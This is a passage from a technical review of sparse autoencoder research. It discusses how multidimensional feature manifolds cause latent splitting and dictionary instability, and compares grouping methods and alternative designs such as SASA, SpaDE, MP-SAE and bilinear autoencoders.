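The model conditions on the other latents because two latents can fire together simply because both tend to fire with a third. Suppose a "winter" latent fires on 10% of tokens. A "snow" latent and a "scarf" latent each fire on half of those tokens and on 5% of the rest, independently of each other once we know whether "winter" fires. They fire together on 2.7% of tokens, three times as often as chance would predict, but the coupling between them is zero. If the dictionary had no latent for their shared topic, the coupling would not be zero.

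The three arrangements should leave different patterns of couplings within a group:

| Arrangement | Size of the group | Couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about q | mostly positive, because the latents fire together |
| Shattering | much larger than q | mostly negative, because one latent's firing excludes the others |
| Dilution | much larger than q | mixed |

A strong coupling of either sign can therefore indicate that two latents belong to the same manifold. To find groups of such latents, Bhalla and colleagues fit the model with a penalty that removes weak couplings. They then apply a standard algorithm for detecting communities in networks to the absolute values of the couplings, and check whether each group's activations lie mostly in a few dimensions.

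Negative couplings are hard to estimate for rare latents. If two latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and are independent, they should fire together about once in a million tokens, so finding no joint firing in a million tokens is weak evidence that they exclude each other. Dilution, which trained autoencoders seem to use, is also the hardest arrangement to group, because its mixed couplings do not form clear communities.

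Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a 32,768-latent BatchTopK dictionary for Llama. They found separate groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias, which they already knew from labelled prompts, and a new group for uncertainty in scientific text, ordered by the degree of measurement error and imprecision. They present the new group as a hypothesis worth testing. They regard grouping latents after training as a workaround.

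### Five measures compared

To choose a measure, they tested whether each candidate linked latents of the same concept more strongly than latents of different concepts. They used the three most important latents for each of three concepts (colour, weekday and temperature).

| Measure | Separation of the three groups |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | among the two clearest |
| Conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when the other does) | among the two clearest |
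| Pointwise mutual information (how far joint firing exceeds chance, on a log scale) | less clear |
| Correlation of activation strengths (Pearson) | failed |
| Decoder cosine | failed |

This is a very small test. Nine latents form 36 pairs, and in only nine of those pairs do both latents belong to the same concept. The researchers judged the separation from plots. The simple conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model, so the comparison does not show that the more complicated model is needed.

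The choice of latents may also have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. If the researchers chose them with the same procedure as for restricted R², the procedure would have favored latents whose directions differ, because it removes what one direction explains before choosing the next. Decoder cosine does sometimes work, since Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping latents with similar directions.

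### Why cosine can find a topic and miss a curve

The failure of decoder cosine is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that decoder directions predict which latents fire in the same texts. They measured an overall tendency across the dictionary, using blocks of text instead of single tokens, so it can hold even if latents on the same curve have dissimilar directions.

No mathematical rule connects the decoder cosine of two latents to how they fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or a cosine of 0 and always fire in proportion. The first case occurs, for example, when two latents share a direction but divide the inputs between them. The second occurs, for example, when two perpendicular latents represent a segment that runs diagonally between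 them.

A circle suggests how decoder cosine can follow a broad topic and still fail to identify a curve. Suppose seven weekday latents have directions spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin. The cosine is 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three steps apart, and the average over all pairs is −0.17. If every direction also contains a common "weekday" component that makes up half of its squared length, the cosines for days one, two and three steps apart become 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, and the average becomes 0.42.

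A component shared by the latents raises their cosine similarity, while the differences that form the curve lower it. If the shared component were large, the latents would form a visible group. Without one, latents on opposite sides of the circle would look unrelated or opposed.

Comparing latents by their effect on the output has a related weakness. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity between two latents' effects equals their co-activation multiplied by a cosine in output space. Two latents that never fire together therefore have a similarity of zero, even if they cover neighbouring parts of the same curve. A measure can identify a shattered manifold only if it treats latents that systematically exclude each other as linked.

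### Later tests of grouping

Fel and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Bhalla's, ran a second synthetic test in June 2026. They matched each shape to the unit whose firing best predicted its presence and measured how well that unit reconstructed the shape. A TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53, against a ceiling of 0.99, and broke the multidimensional shapes into pieces.

In August, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) reported an independent test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They put 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight segments and half curved, with four active at a time. The subspaces had to overlap because there were too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram also made a version of the data in which some features tended to occur together. Bhalla and colleagues had drawn their shapes independently, so their synthetic test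 did not contain the correlations that the Ising model is meant to remove.

| Unit matched to each feature | Average R², independent features | Average R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Group found with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Group found with partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Single latents score low partly because one direction cannot reconstruct a curve. It is more useful to compare the two grouping methods, which both use firing statistics. Partial correlation measures the link between two latents after accounting for the others, much as the Ising model does. It lost far less accuracy than the other method when the features were correlated, which supports the reasoning behind the Ising model, though not the model itself.

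Independent evidence is less favorable on real networks. Before this test, Jerpelea and Ananthram tried using correlations between latents and an Ising-style analysis to recover manifolds from autoencoders trained on vision models, "but without great success".

### Unstable dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between training runs to the many equally good ways of tiling a curve. To test this, they compared their autoencoders using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total distance. Decoder directions matched poorly, and activations on random text matched only slightly better. When they used only inputs from one manifold, the activations aligned strongly.

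The result fits their explanation, but it fits others too. All the main autoencoders reconstruct the activations well, so each must preserve the arrangement of points on a given manifold, whatever caused their latents to differ. The autoencoders also had different designs, and their latents would differ even without curved features because each design favors its own kind of geometry.

Rotated tilings of a circle can also explain only some of the mismatch between runs. If two runs each tile the circle with N evenly spaced latents, but at different rotations, the cosine between each latent and its nearest match is at least cos(180°/N), which is 0.71 for four latents and 0.90 for seven. Paulo and Belrose counted latents as shared from a cosine of 0.7, so the latents in these tilings would count as shared unless each tiling had only three. The explanation works better for features that span more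 dimensions, where a few latents leave wider gaps. The recurring subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found are better evidence for this higher-dimensional version.

Dictionaries can also fail when no features are curved. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four designs failed even though every feature was a single direction. Poor optimisation or an unsuitable L0 could therefore cause some of the instability in real networks.

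Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose instead that the network has a unique set of feature directions. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features, and a larger one recovers more. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different text, should then share many latents. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different text shared 26–59% of their features.

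This much persistence is hard to reconcile with the idea that most latents are arbitrary pieces of curves. But the theory predicts overlap without ruling out manifolds, and the remaining 30% could include tiled features. The models also produce one vector for a whole text, whereas most evidence of instability comes from single-token activations. Suvorikova and colleagues add that in larger dictionaries, latents with little total activation contribute substantially to the mismatch between seeds. Their low activation could reflect rare features as easily as small tiles.

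### Weak steering through single latents

The other claim is that changing a single latent often steers a model poorly because it pushes the activation off the manifold. For example, the weekdays might lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday's latent pointing along (0.62, 0.78). Adding that latent to Monday at strength 1 gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway to Tuesday in angle and 1.8 times as far from the origin as any day. At strength 5, the angle is still short of Tuesday's, and the vector's length is 5.7 instead of 1. Reaching Tuesday also requires lowering Monday's latent.

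This mechanism is sound for any tiled curve, but Bhalla and colleagues did not compare steering with single latents to steering along the averages on the same prompts. A weak effect could also have other causes. If several latents cover the same region, the others still represent the value when one is switched off, and this would also happen with redundant latents for a straight feature. Changing a latent that has absorbed part of another feature changes both features. Hoang and colleagues found that the effect of removing a latent usually had no stable direction across contexts.

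Another possible explanation is that some latents are inert, which Bal attributes to TopK nearly always selecting other latents. This explains failed deletions better than failed steering, because setting an inert latent to a chosen value can still work.

One could test the manifold explanation against the others by steering both curved and straight features in two ways, with a single latent and along the averages, using changes of equal size. If curvature is the cause, steering along the averages should work better than steering with a single latent for the curved features, and about equally well for the straight ones.

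## How dimension drives feature splitting, and autoencoders built to avoid it

A dictionary that tiles a curve shows feature splitting, which means it spreads one feature over several latents, often more as the dictionary grows. The best-known example is the base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split features and still score well on the usual evaluations. Correlated features and poor encoders can contribute to splitting, but a feature with more than one dimension can cause it even without them.

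### One circle, one latent at a time

Suppose a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may fire at each point. The latent can only rescale its own direction, so a point at angle θ from that direction has a reconstruction error of at least sin θ. With N evenly spaced directions, the worst points lie halfway between two of them, at an angle of π/N. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius therefore requires

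sin(π/N) ≤ 0.1

The sine is 0.101 for N = 31 and 0.098 for N = 32, so the circle needs 32 latents to keep the worst-case error below 10%. Keeping it below 5% would take 63. Training minimises the average squared error instead of the worst case, and 19 latents are enough to explain 99% of the variance.

If two latents may fire at once, three directions at 120° reconstruct the circle exactly, along with the rest of the plane, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions and is a non-negative combination of them. A one-pass ReLU encoder can't compute this code, but it can compute an exact code with four directions at right angles, where each axis has one latent for positive values and one for negative values.

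### Growth with dimension and precision

With one active latent and a 10% error, each direction covers a cap of the sphere with a half-angle of 5.7°. Dividing the area of the whole sphere by the area of one cap gives a lower limit on the number of latents:

| Dimensions of the feature's span | Latents needed with one active |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | at least 399 |
| 4 | at least about 4,700 |

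Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general bound. For a feature that spans q dimensions and has length t, an error of at most ε with k < q active latents requires

N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((q − k)/k)

where C does not depend on the error. The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat subspace, which passes close to only a thin band of the sphere, and the band's area shrinks in proportion to (ε/t)^(q − k). N directions form at most about Nᵏ such groups, whose bands together have to cover the feature's values. In four dimensions, the exponent is 3 with one active latent and 1 with two. Once k reaches q, a set of q directions is enough at any precision. The proof allows negative activations, which would halve the count for the circle to 16.

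Dalili and Mahdavi call q the intrinsic dimension, but this report calls it the span dimension. The bound assumes that the values fill at least a patch of the sphere, which a curve through many dimensions doesn't do. For example, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six dimensions but has only one coordinate, and ten latents follow it closely. The number of latents needed to tile such a curve grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Exponential growth therefore applies to features with many independent coordinates.

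### Why an L1 penalty favors extra latents

The bound forces splitting only when an autoencoder uses fewer latents for a feature than the feature has dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that an L1 penalty favors splitting even when the correct axes are available.

For the point at 45° on the unit circle, with λ = 0.2, a dictionary with one latent for each axis has optimal activations of 0.607 each and a loss of 0.263. A single latent in the direction of the point needs an activation of only 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.190. Absorption lowers the loss in the same way, by replacing two activations with one that is smaller than their sum.

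The theorem starts from a dictionary with the correct perpendicular axes and a spare latent. As the spare latent's direction rotates towards the diagonal, the loss stays constant until the latent begins to fire, and then falls, so the correct axes are not a minimum of the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that the same step repeats until every point lies within an angle of about λ/t of some direction, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(q − 1) latents.

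They conclude that training drives dictionaries into this exponential regime, but the theorem proves something weaker. It shows that a downhill path exists for one feature of constant strength when every input gets its best possible code. Real encoders don't find the best codes, and real features compete for latents. The proof also doesn't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty. However, TopK's shared limit on active latents creates a similar pressure, because using one latent for the circle frees another for a different feature.

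Real dictionaries show much milder redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of existing autoencoders and divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of principal components that capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. Perpendicular directions would have a ratio of about 1.25, because about 80% of the axes are needed to capture 80% of the variance. A code with a positive and a negative latent for each axis would have a ratio of 2 to 2.5. The clusters may not correspond to single features, but the ratios show no sign of exponential splitting.

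### Groups of latents as the unit

To remove the incentive to split, Dalili and Mahdavi designed the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), whose basic unit is a group of r decoder directions:

1. The encoder computes r numbers for each group. They can be positive or negative.
2. The autoencoder keeps the s groups whose numbers form the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the numbers in each remaining group by the group's directions and adds up the results.

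Sparsity applies only to the choice of groups, so a point on the diagonal of a group's plane counts as no less sparse than a point on an axis. A separate penalty on the singular values of each group's combined encoder and decoder pushes unneeded dimensions towards zero, so r is only an upper limit on a group's dimension. For one feature of constant strength and one active group, they prove that the best solution puts the whole feature in a single group if r is at least q and the penalty is not too large. Dividing the feature between two groups would increase the total penalty because each group would need all q dimensions.

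They trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with 2,048 groups of six latents, ten of them active at a time, and trained five standard designs on the same data:

| Autoencoder | Interpretability score | Mean absorption | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.710 | 0.267 | 1.000 |
| JumpReLU | 0.698 | 0.553 | 1.000 |
| Gated | 0.669 | 0.240 | 1.000 |
| TopK | 0.831 | 0.114 | 0.993 |
| BatchTopK | 0.840 | 0.192 | 0.993 |
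| SASA | 0.833 | 0.046 | 0.989 |

The first three autoencoders had an explained variance of 1.000, so they were probably barely sparse, and TopK and BatchTopK are more useful comparisons. SASA's clear advantage over these two is lower absorption. Part of that advantage follows from its design, because if a general and a specific property share a group, the general latent almost always fires when the specific one does.

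On Mistral 7B, SASA explained 98.6% of the variance with 80 active latents, while an existing autoencoder explained 96.7% with 285. SASA was trained on 500 million tokens, half as many as the existing autoencoder, and mean absorption fell from 24.0% to 18.3%.

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that groups need less data in theory. Their formula for groups grows only with q², whereas a tiling needs at least one training sample for each of its exponentially many directions. But for features with few dimensions, the formulas give a smaller number for the tiling. For a three-dimensional feature in GPT-2 Small, at 10% error and 95% confidence, the group formula gives about 1.2 million samples and the tiling formula a few thousand. The two become comparable only at about six dimensions. The group formula gives a sufficient number of samples and the tiling formula a necessary one, so neither predicts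 how much data training will actually take.

One SASA group in GPT-2 has six directions and responds to days, months, years and seasons. In an ordinary dictionary, Engels and colleagues had found 35 latents for days, months and years, in three clusters. The SASA group covers a topic rather than one feature. A token is rarely both a weekday and a month, so the group would probably count as a mixture under Engels and colleagues' reducibility test. The SASA researchers fitted a linear map from the group's six coordinates to twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each month, and the seasons then appeared around the circle in the right order. With six coordinates and twelve points, the fit guarantees part of this order.

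SASA finds the subspace but not meaningful axes within it, because any rotation of a group's directions works equally well. Dalili and Mahdavi list this as a limitation and leave steering with the groups to future work. They also consider training still too resource-intensive for very large models.

### Whether larger dictionaries waste their latents

If a common manifold can always use more latents, a growing dictionary might keep refining that manifold and never reach rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. A dictionary of N latents gives Nᵢ of them to feature i, which occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and has a loss of Lᵢ(Nᵢ) when present. The best allocation minimises

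Σ pᵢLᵢ(Nᵢ), with N₁ + N₂ + … = N

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular, so it leaves out absorption and interference.

If every feature needs exactly one latent, the dictionary learns the N most common features. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with a feature's rank as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as Nᵢ^−β. At the best allocation, an extra latent reduces the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, which makes Nᵢ proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). There are two regimes:

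| Condition | Number of features found | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | proportional to N | proportional to N^−α |
| β < α | proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) | proportional to N^−β |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features, and the most common feature takes up about a third of all latents. A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, α was 0.5, and β was far smaller. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

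Whether real dictionaries behave like this depends on α and β, which are unknown. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the firing frequencies of latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. Estimates of α from latent frequencies are uncertain anyway, because absorption and tiling change those frequencies.

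They estimated β by training autoencoders on single artificial manifolds. On spheres of constant radius, the loss kept falling as they added latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and the loss was still falling beyond 10,000 latents. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, enough for a positive and a negative latent on each axis. Features in real networks vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against harmful scaling.

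They also looked for tiling in real dictionaries by measuring the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the cosines were higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined further, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, so these pairs were not tiling. In a dictionary for the vision model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

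The cosine check works well for circles, where 32 evenly spaced directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98 between neighbours. It is weaker for features with more dimensions. If a thousand directions were spread evenly over a sphere in six dimensions, the similarity between neighbours would be only about 0.8, so the check could miss a heavily tiled manifold of this kind. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents this way.

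### Which concepts each encoder can isolate

The plateau with varying radius is surprising, because an ideal code under an L1 penalty would favor tiling at any radius. The likely explanation is that the encoder uses a fixed threshold. If a ReLU latent fires within 15° of its direction on a circle of radius 1, the same threshold makes it fire within 61° at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5. The latent therefore can't cover the same narrow range of angles at every radius. TopK compares latents with one another, so the region where each one fires depends mainly on angle. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU, and their plateau may not hold for TopK.

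Because a latent can isolate a concept only if it fires where the concept lies, each encoder carries assumptions about the concepts, which Hindupur and colleagues work out:

| Encoder | Separability it assumes | Dimensions it assumes | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others | can differ between concepts | those surrounded by other concepts |
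| TopK | concepts differ in angle | the same for every concept | those with more than k dimensions |

A test of separability used clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and others farther out. No straight line could separate the inner clusters from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. TopK had middling scores on both.

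Another test used five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU activated more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which can also vary the number of active latents between inputs.

Their alternative, SpaDE, compares the activation vector with learned points instead of directions:

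z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Here wᵢ is the point for latent i, and λ controls how quickly a latent's activation falls with distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every value and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the activations sum to 1. For squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2, with λ = 1, the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Each latent's activation also depends on how close the other points are, so the regions can take many shapes, and the number of active latents can vary.

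SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both clusters in the plane. On activations of the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of images, its best latents were more specific than those of the other three designs, with perfect scores for tench, English springers, French horns and gas pumps. The SpaDE autoencoder trained on these activations had only 200 latents. SpaDE also isolated parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

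All these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, which suit an encoder based on distance. But an activation vector in a language model usually combines many features. SpaDE reconstructs it as a weighted average of learned vectors, and Bhalla and colleagues proved that this kind of code cannot separate manifolds that occur together. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of designing for known geometry and do not claim it is the best autoencoder in general. They also warn that its latents can become too specialised.

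### Hierarchies and matching pursuit

Other designs keep single directions but choose them in sequence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* turns matching pursuit into an autoencoder called MP-SAE. After each step, the unexplained part of the activation is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this classical property to explain why the reconstruction error falls steadily with each step.

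MP-SAE suits hierarchies in which concepts at different levels are perpendicular, while concepts at the same level may overlap. The researchers tested this with 11 general and nine specific artificial concepts, with the specific ones grouped under three of the general ones. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed the general directions into the specific ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but introduced negative overlaps between specific concepts under the same parent. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relation when concepts at the same level overlapped little or moderately, but its accuracy also fell when they overlapped strongly.

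On four vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports a higher R² for MP-SAE than for standard designs with the same number of active latents. The directions in MP-SAE's dictionaries overlapped more overall, but those used for any one input overlapped less. A good code therefore doesn't require low overlap across the whole dictionary. Users can also add steps to MP-SAE after training without increasing the error, whereas a TopK autoencoder can get worse when k changes.

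In tests on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, standard SAE latents mostly responded to either images or text, but many MP-SAE latents responded to both. The researchers suggest that once early steps have explained what is specific to images or text, later steps can find what the two share.

The results for text-only models are preliminary, so it is uncertain whether these advantages carry over to large language models. The encoder's greedy choice of directions can also go wrong, because it never revises an early choice based on later ones. The researchers expect the design to suit flat or categorical concepts less well. Since each latent still has one direction, users must find the latents that together represent a curve.

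### Quadratic latents

Bilinear autoencoders change what a single latent can detect by making each latent a quadratic function of the activation vector, built from products of its entries. According to *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), a single latent responds strongly within a cone-like region that has no sharp boundary. The latent's output is the same for x and −x, and it can be negative. The sum of several latents is also quadratic and can pick out more complicated shapes, such as tilted cones and paraboloids.

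For a circle with perpendicular axes u and v, a suitable combination is

(u·x)² + (v·x)²

This combination has the same value at every point on the circle, so it detects the feature regardless of the feature's value. A linear readout without an offset can't do this, because its output changes sign between opposite points. But distinguishing one weekday from another takes further latents, and no quadratic latent can distinguish exactly opposite points, because its output is the same for x and −x.

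In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report that multidimensional features are very common in language models, and that combined latents consistently lower reconstruction error. Autoencoders with different geometric assumptions also recovered the same subspace with different dictionary entries, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found subspaces that recurred across seeds. Lower error shows that quadratic latents are a useful description of the activations, but interventions would be needed to show that a model uses the same shapes.

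The designs divide the work differently even on a simple circle:

| Design | One way to represent a circle | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 1 | 32 directions, for an error within 10% | one direction is enough at each point |
| SASA | one group with two signed coordinates | each feature fits in a group of fixed maximum size |
| SpaDE | seven points on the circle, two active at a time, for an error within 10% | concepts lie in separate regions of space |
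| MP-SAE | four directions at right angles, chosen in two steps | concepts at different levels are perpendicular |
| Bilinear autoencoder | a quadratic function that is constant on the circle | opposite points need not be told apart |

The tests of SASA, SpaDE and MP-SAE used different models and compared each design with standard autoencoders, not with the other two. A direct comparison would train all three on the same layer of a large language model, with equal limits on active numbers and training data, and then intervene on features of known dimension.
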